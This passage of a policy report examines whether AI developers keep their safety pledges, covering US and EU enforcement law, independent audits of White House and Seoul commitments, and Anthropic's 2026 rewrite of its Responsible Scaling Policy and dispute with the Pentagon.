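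| US securities law | Do not mislead investors about important facts | Damages and fines; prison for wilful fraud | Securities and Exchange Commission, Justice Department, investors | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
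| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; the code sets out one way to do so | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

**Deceptive statements.** A company can break a promise without having deceived anyone, if it meant the promise when it made it. But a safety framework on its website continues to describe how the company behaves, so a developer that secretly stops running the promised tests and leaves the framework online is misleading anyone who reads it. The Federal Trade Commission would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, few of whom read safety frameworks before choosing a chatbot.

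**Statements to investors.** The federal rule against securities fraud covers private companies as well as listed ones. Investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important. Vague ideals are a weak basis for a claim. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics code, shareholders sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their case, holding that the code was "inherently aspirational." A statement that a particular model had passed a particular test would be easier to prove false. The rule protects investors, who may gain when a company drops an expensive safety measure, and gives no claim to people whom an unsafe model might injure.

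The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company violates the law if it breaks its own published framework, even though it chose the thresholds. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law bars companies from punishing certain safety staff who report serious dangers, which should make breaches easier to discover.

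New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 after amendments that the governor negotiated with the legislature. It differs mainly in requiring faster incident reports, setting higher penalties for repeated violations and creating an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Both state laws face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

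The EU's AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act applies to all of them if they offer their models in the EU. A company that refuses the code must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission fines companies for violating the Act, not for breaking the code itself. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

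The size of the penalty greatly affects whether these laws could hold a developer to a costly promise. Suppose that a company has worldwide turnover of 20 billion, in dollars or euros, and that delaying a model would cost it 50 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is 2 per cent of the cost of waiting, so the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum is 600 million, which would make the breach unprofitable if the chance of paying it were above about one in twelve. These figures leave out lost customers and court orders, and regulators seldom impose the maximum.

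### Weakening a framework lawfully

A company may usually weaken its own framework. No general rule of American law makes it keep a voluntary policy forever, and SB 53 does not require the attorney general to approve changes. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That provision does not require advance notice to the public, and the justification does not have to persuade anyone. The amended New York law takes much the same approach.

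California thus penalises developers for breaking their frameworks but lets them adopt weaker ones. A company that cannot finish a promised test before a planned release has a reason to remove the promise first. Because developers have 30 days to publish a change, one might change a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule several weeks later. It is not clear under SB 53 whether the old published version would still bind the company in the meantime, so publishing before the release would be safer.

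Consumer law can limit a company's freedom to change a promise that customers have already relied on. Gateway Learning, which sold *Hooked on Phonics*, promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as unfair and brought a case in 2004, which the company settled. A promise about how a developer will test a future model is less like this case, because customers have usually handed over nothing in reliance on it. A promise about safeguards on a service they have already paid for would be closer to it.

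European rules are stricter about both disclosing changes and what can be changed. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter must give the AI Office its updated framework within five business days of confirming a change, and explain what it changed and why. It must still meet the AI Act's requirement to assess and reduce serious risks. Deleting a safeguard it needed to meet that requirement would be unlawful even if it promptly told the AI Office.

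## Audits of whether AI developers keep their pledges

Most of the evidence on whether developers keep their pledges comes from academics and non-profits. They cannot demand documents, so they score companies on public information. The results depend heavily on what each company chooses to publish and on how the auditor scores missing information.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required, and none otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the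 480 scores. The team calls this substantial agreement, though two people scoring at random would have agreed on about 240. The two researchers settled the remaining scores in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, Cohere 43 and Apple 13. In the paper's text, the other five (Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI) are listed at about 37 each, but in its tables Scale AI is at 40 and Palantir at 47.

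The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The companies competing hardest therefore scored best, which one would not expect if competition alone weakened pledges. But these large companies also publish a lot about their models, so this is weak evidence either way.

### One score, from pledge to point

The commitment on securing model weights includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues turned this into a two-part test. The company must restrict access to authorised staff who need it, and the restriction must apply to the weights themselves, so limits on access to code or data do not count. They gave Anthropic a score of zero because the security policy they found described tools for managing access but did not specify that these covered the weights.

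Anthropic may well limit access to its model weights, despite scoring zero on that indicator. A zero can mean that a company has no such limit, keeps its limit private, or described it too vaguely. On a neighbouring indicator, the same researchers gave Anthropic a point for security measures aimed specifically at protecting its weights, including controls that require two people to act together. One clearer sentence in the policy might have earned the missing point, which would have given Anthropic 25 points out of 30, level with OpenAI at the top.

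Scores also depend on how auditors treat a pledge that hardly applies to a company. As far as Wang and colleagues know, Palantir does not train frontier models, so in their tables they give it full marks for model-weight security by default. In their text, however, they list it among eleven companies that scored zero. They report both averages for that commitment, 23 per cent with full marks for Palantir and 17 per cent with zero.

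### Which pledges companies keep

The table shows the average for each commitment, and the indicators met by the most and the fewest of the sixteen companies. The row on weights excludes Palantir's default points.

| Commitment | Average | Met by most | Met by fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Tools to identify the company's own output (15) | Marking audio (14) |
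| Report publicly on models | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations (5) |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Safety research (12) | Giving safety teams real authority (2) |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing non-public information with government (2) |
| Red-team models | 35% | Using outside testers (8) | Covering every listed risk (2) |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
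| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme (7) | Setting up a new scheme (4) |
| Secure model weights | 17% | Security measures for weights (4) | Detecting insider threats (1) |

The score in the top row is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

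The pattern arises partly because outsiders can check some pledges more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, but a detailed account of how it guards its model weights might help a thief. Visibility cannot explain the whole pattern, however. All sixteen companies described what their models could do and only five reported safety evaluations for severe risks, although both could go in the same public document. A scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, yet the average score for that commitment was just 34 per cent, which surprised Wang and colleagues.

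Companies seem more likely to keep a pledge when they gain from doing so. Describing a model's capabilities helps to sell it, so a company would probably do that without a pledge. A safety evaluation may produce an embarrassing result, and a reward scheme pays outsiders to look for one. Such a scheme costs little compared with training a frontier model, so expense does not explain the pattern well. The explanation based on gain is an inference from the pattern, since nobody has measured what each pledge costs each company. Securing model weights is both expensive and hard to observe, so either the expense or the difficulty of observing it could explain its low score.

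### What the companies and the auditors add

Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of these accounts. Meta counted the public release of material about its models as information sharing, but the researchers counted only what companies shared beyond that. Salesforce took credit for a reward scheme without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers recommended the format of Anthropic's account to other companies because it lists each commitment beside the actions meant to fulfil it.

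The auditors acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could fully honour the other seven and still score badly on them. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point shows only that a company did something, which it might have done without signing.

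### The Seoul trackers

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed at least ten of the sixteen original signatories as having published one, including Meta and xAI.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, checking whether each company had met every component of the promise. On 19 February, about a week after the summit, it reported that most had not, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI had published frameworks, so whether they kept the promise depends on whether it required those frameworks to be adequate. The Midas Project did find strengths in the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which covered biological weapons, cybersecurity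 and models that act on their own or deceive their developers.

Neither tracker tested whether companies did what their frameworks required. The UK and Republic of Korea governments also added organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, so an auditor using the longer list would include companies that had almost no time to comply.

### The review of July 2026

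The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found leading companies backing away from safety protocols, according to the public-radio report *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026). The index is the fourth edition of a scorecard from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used news reports and a survey as well as company documents, so they could catch some conduct that contradicted a published policy.

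Seven outside experts then graded the companies: Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Each graded the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential. The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

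| Company | Overall | Since December 2025 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Unchanged | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unchanged | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | Down from D | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Unchanged | D | D- | F |
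| xAI | F | Down from D | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | New | D- | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their own danger limits. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, said that Anthropic would now consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same, that OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped the pledge altogether.

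The overall grades barely reflect this. Of the four companies, only OpenAI got a lower grade than in December, and Meta's rose. Each grade averages dozens of practices, so it can rise even when a company withdraws the promise that would have been hardest to keep.

The grades are an uncertain guide to change for other reasons too. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Since then the institute has added two indicators and a new reviewer. xAI's fall from D to F may partly reflect its failure to answer the survey this time, although reviewers also criticised it for serious harms, including sexualised images of minors. OpenAI's grade also fell, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, and one passage of the review still gives it a C+.

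Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two indicators do seem to reward agreement with the institute, one by giving credit for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a statement it organised against superintelligence. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. This complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no safety framework.

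The institute accepts that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues gave companies a zero when they found no evidence on weights. Neither approach shows how well companies protect their weights.

### Broken or revised

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the companies have "all broken promises now". For the pause pledges, the review's evidence mostly shows that the companies revoked their promises rather than broke them, since they openly replaced one policy with another. To determine whether a company also broke its old policy while it was in force, an auditor needs to know the order of events, because the current policy alone doesn't show whether the company skipped a promised test before or after deleting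 the promise.

The same review describes a plainer breach by Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai. Both promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, but sixteen months later the institute found none. This got less attention than the pause pledges, perhaps because these companies had made less detailed promises and had no pause rule to withdraw.

### What a test of bargaining power would need

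Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped, because rivals would overtake any developer that stopped. This could well be why the pause pledges weakened, but the audits cannot establish it, because other changes in the same period might also have led a company to rewrite its policy. Test results became harder to interpret, new state laws took effect and the American government turned against regulation.

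To test the effect of competition on pledges, auditors would have to keep every version of each pledge and record the dates it was published and took effect. They would also need to date changes in each developer's competitive position, such as a rival's release of a better model or the loss of a large customer. If a developer weakened a pledge before falling behind, falling behind cannot have been the reason unless the developer saw it coming.

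Auditors would also need a comparison group. Suppose that, within six months, developers that had fallen behind weakened 8 of the 20 promises that were hardest for them to keep, and developers that had kept their position weakened 6 of 20, perhaps because governments had lost interest. If the two groups were otherwise alike, falling behind would account for at most 10 percentage points of the first group's 40% rate. Auditors could make a second comparison inside each company, using promises that a rival's progress does not make harder to keep, such as protection for whistleblowers.

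Some of the material already exists. METR's list gives each framework's publication date and, for some, the date of the last update. The Future of Life Institute has historical data from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, but used it to choose which companies to grade. Wang and colleagues published the reason for every score, so others could repeat their audit. Their evidence ends less than three weeks before the administration that obtained the White House commitments left office, so a repeat of the audit could compare conduct before and after that change. Companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, could serve as a rough comparison group.

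Developers unaffected by a shift in competition would be harder to find, because one strong release can put every rival behind at once. With only a handful of frontier developers to compare, even a careful audit might rule out some explanations without showing which of the rest is correct.

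## Safety frameworks rewritten as rivals advanced

Anthropic dates its changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and keeps earlier versions online, so outsiders can compare its pledges over time. The policy was the first safety framework and contained the best-known promise to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026.

### The original promise and its exceptions

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures for more capable models. ASL-3 mainly guards against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a new capability level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an essay by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the company's promise "not to train or deploy models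 capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

The promise always had an exception for the conduct of rivals. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would press the American government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people seem to have thought the promise was binding.

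In 2024 Anthropic admitted to some small breaches. It said it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added danger minimal, and its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

In 2025 the company changed two commitments that were about to fall due. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, about a week before it first applied ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. The reason is plausible, but the timing was convenient. By the time Claude Opus 4 came out that month,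 the Effective Altruism Forum had a post titled *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

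| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if the required safeguards are not ready | No general promise; delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Safeguards already in place | ASL-3 | Anthropic keeps ASL-3 whatever rivals do |
| Protecting model weights from states | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Numbered levels, two steps ahead | Arguments that a model is safe, with no fixed list of measures |
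| AI that does AI research | A case for safety is due when a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, at which the industry should make a strong argument for safety |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Omitted without explanation |

The change to security probably saved Anthropic more money than any other change. The recommended standard, from the research institute RAND, would protect a model from theft by a hostile state. RAND considers its higher standard, for attacks by the most capable states, "currently not possible" to meet.

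Anthropic also made new promises. It publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks their benefits justify that danger. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. If Anthropic proceeds partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe the competition and its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report.

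A second new document, the safety *roadmap*, lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. They are "not hard commitments", though the company says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, though the company assessed the result itself.

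The third addition was outside review of the risk reports. Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms.

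An early example suggests that external review can be more than a formality. Anthropic's February report concluded that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But a critical review does not oblige the company to delay a model, as the old promise could have.

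### What Anthropic promises about competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the conditional promises that partly replace the old one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
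| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

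Neither promise to delay applies in a close race if even one rival is careless. Yet Anthropic worries most about this situation and would lose the most by pausing in it. The promises in the appendix therefore apply when Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting.

The standard of evidence also limits these promises. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models, and a 70 per cent chance of getting strong evidence that any given one of them is safe. If those chances are independent, it has only a 24 per cent chance of getting such evidence for all four. The second promise would usually not apply, even if every competitor were careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

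Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to begin with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless, and it now begins with looser ones that it tightens if rivals are careful or far behind. The two approaches might produce the same behaviour if everyone knew what everyone else was doing. Without that knowledge, Anthropic now stays with the looser requirements, whereas before it would have kept the strict ones.

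### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. This is a fairly strong statement of intent, but it would be hard to show that the company had not strongly considered a pause.

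Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This tightened the policy, because Anthropic's management no longer decides alone who examines its work.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model previously met it if it could significantly help a capable team make them, but now it must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said the new threshold matched the actual threat more closely, and it also looks harder for a model to reach.

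The threshold for automated research changed twice. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model could meet it either by replacing the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or by doubling the rate of AI progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, added that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much.

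For example, suppose the best earlier rate was 10 points a year on some scale of capability. Other sources of progress have since weakened, so this year would bring only 5 points without AI's help but brings 10 with it. Progress has doubled under the April definition, but the July definition would require 20 points.

Anthropic argued that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace is not evidence of that. This seems a fair definition, but the same threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises about competitors apply, so raising it can delay both. Someone who compared only the wording of those promises would miss the change.

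Version 3.4 also reduced the guaranteed audience for a complete risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. In exchange, Anthropic must disclose when it has removed something from the public version. The company still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

The policy's text has not changed since July, but in November the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of it shortly before a planned stock market listing, according to a Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The company also plans to propose a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

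### The company's case for the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Futurism reported that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development without help from regulators.

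Some of the formal models support Anthropic here. Fudenberg and Koh found that a leader who slows down loses profit if the rival never slows. But their result concerns profit rather than safety, and in Gan's model, one lab that slowed down alone still made catastrophe less likely. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the developer that paused had been doing a good deal to make its rivals' models safer, through its research or its example. Anthropic may be right that it does this. But any developer that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses.

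Another argument for the rewrite would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. Under the old rules, deciding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to halt, so the people making that decision had a strong reason to find that it had not. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought this pressure was distorting the company's assessment of risk. Removing the threat of a forced halt should make it easier to report a danger honestly. Anthropic could instead have kept the old rule and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it says no well-established organisations do such work yet.

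Anthropic could also have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Several news outlets described the rewrite as the end of Anthropic's central safety promise. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises TIME's report, adds that the chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously.

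In the terms used here, this was a revocation. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, and there is no public evidence that it had trained or released a model in breach of the old pause rule. It had always been free to revise the policy. But the critics have a good case, because people wanted the promise to hold when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. The company also could not have relied on the exception for careless rivals, because it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

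Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. If the pause promise was one of those practices, some recruits had relied on it, and Anthropic benefited from it for more than two years without ever having to pause.

At Seoul in 2024, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy alone, but other companies and two governments were involved in the Seoul text. The company could argue that this text lets each signatory set its own thresholds and change its approach if it explains why. That argument is probably enough to defend a new threshold, but it is less convincing as a defence of dropping the promise to stop when a model exceeds one.

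Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and say so. Pausing would have meant falling behind other developers, and using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They preferred dropping the promise openly because they thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep a commitment Anthropic would not follow in practice. They also valued the risk reports, which no other frontier developer then matched.

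Williams and Freund still have substantial objections. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused far more outcry than a worrying risk report would. Anthropic also still chooses most of its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund argue that the company could have offered more without much sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. If only regulation can solve the problem, they think Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

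They also feared that other developers would copy the retreat without copying the new reports. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Anthropic's retreat is at most part of the explanation, because all three had added allowances for rivals' conduct to their frameworks a year earlier.

### How other developers allow for rivals

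The table compares the clauses that developers published between 2024 and 2026.

| Framework | How rivals' conduct matters | Limits on its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A less careful rival can let Anthropic lower its safeguards | Anthropic must press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No fixed test |
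| Meta, February 2025 | A danger counts only if Meta's model would uniquely make it possible | Meta makes the assessment |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
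| Anthropic, February 2026 | Careful rivals, or a clear lead, can oblige Anthropic to delay | Anthropic needs strong or clear evidence |

Meta's allowance for rivals' advances is the least obvious, because it is part of the definition of danger. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make a weapon, a similar model from Meta may not make anything newly possible. In that case the rule would not apply, and Meta would not need to relax it.

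OpenAI's 2025 clause was the most demanding of those that let a developer loosen its safeguards. The company had to show that circumstances had changed, and the public announcement would have let critics object. The clause's main weakness was that it compared OpenAI's safeguards with those of the least careful rival. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on some scale and the rival's scored 20, OpenAI could reduce its own to 25 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

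Under all three 2025 frameworks, one careless developer could lower the standard for the others. One state outside the naval treaty did this in 1938, when it refused to disclose the size of its battleships. Anthropic's new clause cannot spread carelessness in quite this way, because the company starts from the looser position. But careless rivals lose nothing under the clause, so it gives them little reason to improve. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so its 2025 clause may change.

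### The comparison with 1918

Anthropic's rewrite differed greatly from the annulment of November 1918. The company wrote the pause promise itself, rather than having it imposed by an adversary. It also publicly reserved the right to change the promise, whereas the Bolsheviks had authorised their annulment in a secret resolution. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, while Russia repudiated every term of the treaty at once.

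If lost leverage was the cause, Anthropic should have fallen behind its rivals before it changed the policy, but it had become a much stronger competitor since 2023. The government's leverage over AI companies is a better candidate, because the government had turned from safety towards competitiveness. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after the change of administration, but the date proves little because he had also started working full-time at Anthropic that January. The White House commitments of 2023 also did not include a promise to pause, so the government had never obtained one from the company. The rewrite appeared during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but it had been in preparation for about a year by then.

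If the cause was a **failed hope that others would follow**, we would expect the company to have kept the commitments it could meet alone and made the rest depend on what others did. Version 3.0 is arranged almost exactly this way. Eleven other companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so the hope had not failed entirely. But Anthropic had also expected governments to make the hardest safeguards a common requirement by the time its models needed them, and they had not.

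The third possibility is that the promise was becoming hard to keep for the first time. Anthropic had put ASL-3 in place with reasonable effort, but the next levels called for security that it might not achieve without years of delay. If so, the company would be expected to keep the safeguards already in place and drop the ones still to come, and it did. The timing also fits, because on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the next threshold for automated research but that a crossing was getting harder to rule out. The two convenient changes of 2025 follow the same pattern on a smaller scale.

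The second and third explanations are hard to separate, because the lack of common rules helped make the promise so burdensome. Together they explain the rewrite much better than a loss of bargaining power does. They also suggest that a company's pledge can fail while the company is doing well, if success brings it to the point where the pledge starts to constrain what it does.

Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November, nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was a smaller step than the old promise could have required, since a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable"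 that month. But the company acted when alarm about AI was high and when, by Amodei's account, it had a commercial lead to give up. The public record doesn't show whether it would have done the same from second place.

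## Government pressure on AI developers in 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's rewritten framework took effect, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War. Hegseth demanded that the company give up two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the government shut it out of defence work. In September, President Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed an accord promising to control and audit their models. The federal government was the stronger party both times, but it first pressed a developer to drop safety limits and later sought safety promises from developers.

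### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, according to the court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". It argued that Claude was not yet safe for either use, according to the judge's summary in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The bans were therefore safety pledges as this report uses the term, although they mainly restricted what a customer could do.

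Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, reports that Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. At the February meeting, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

The government then went beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's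 products removed within 180 days.

Emil Michael, an under secretary, supplied most of the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. He cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael thought the episode raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Media reports in the court record connect the episode to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

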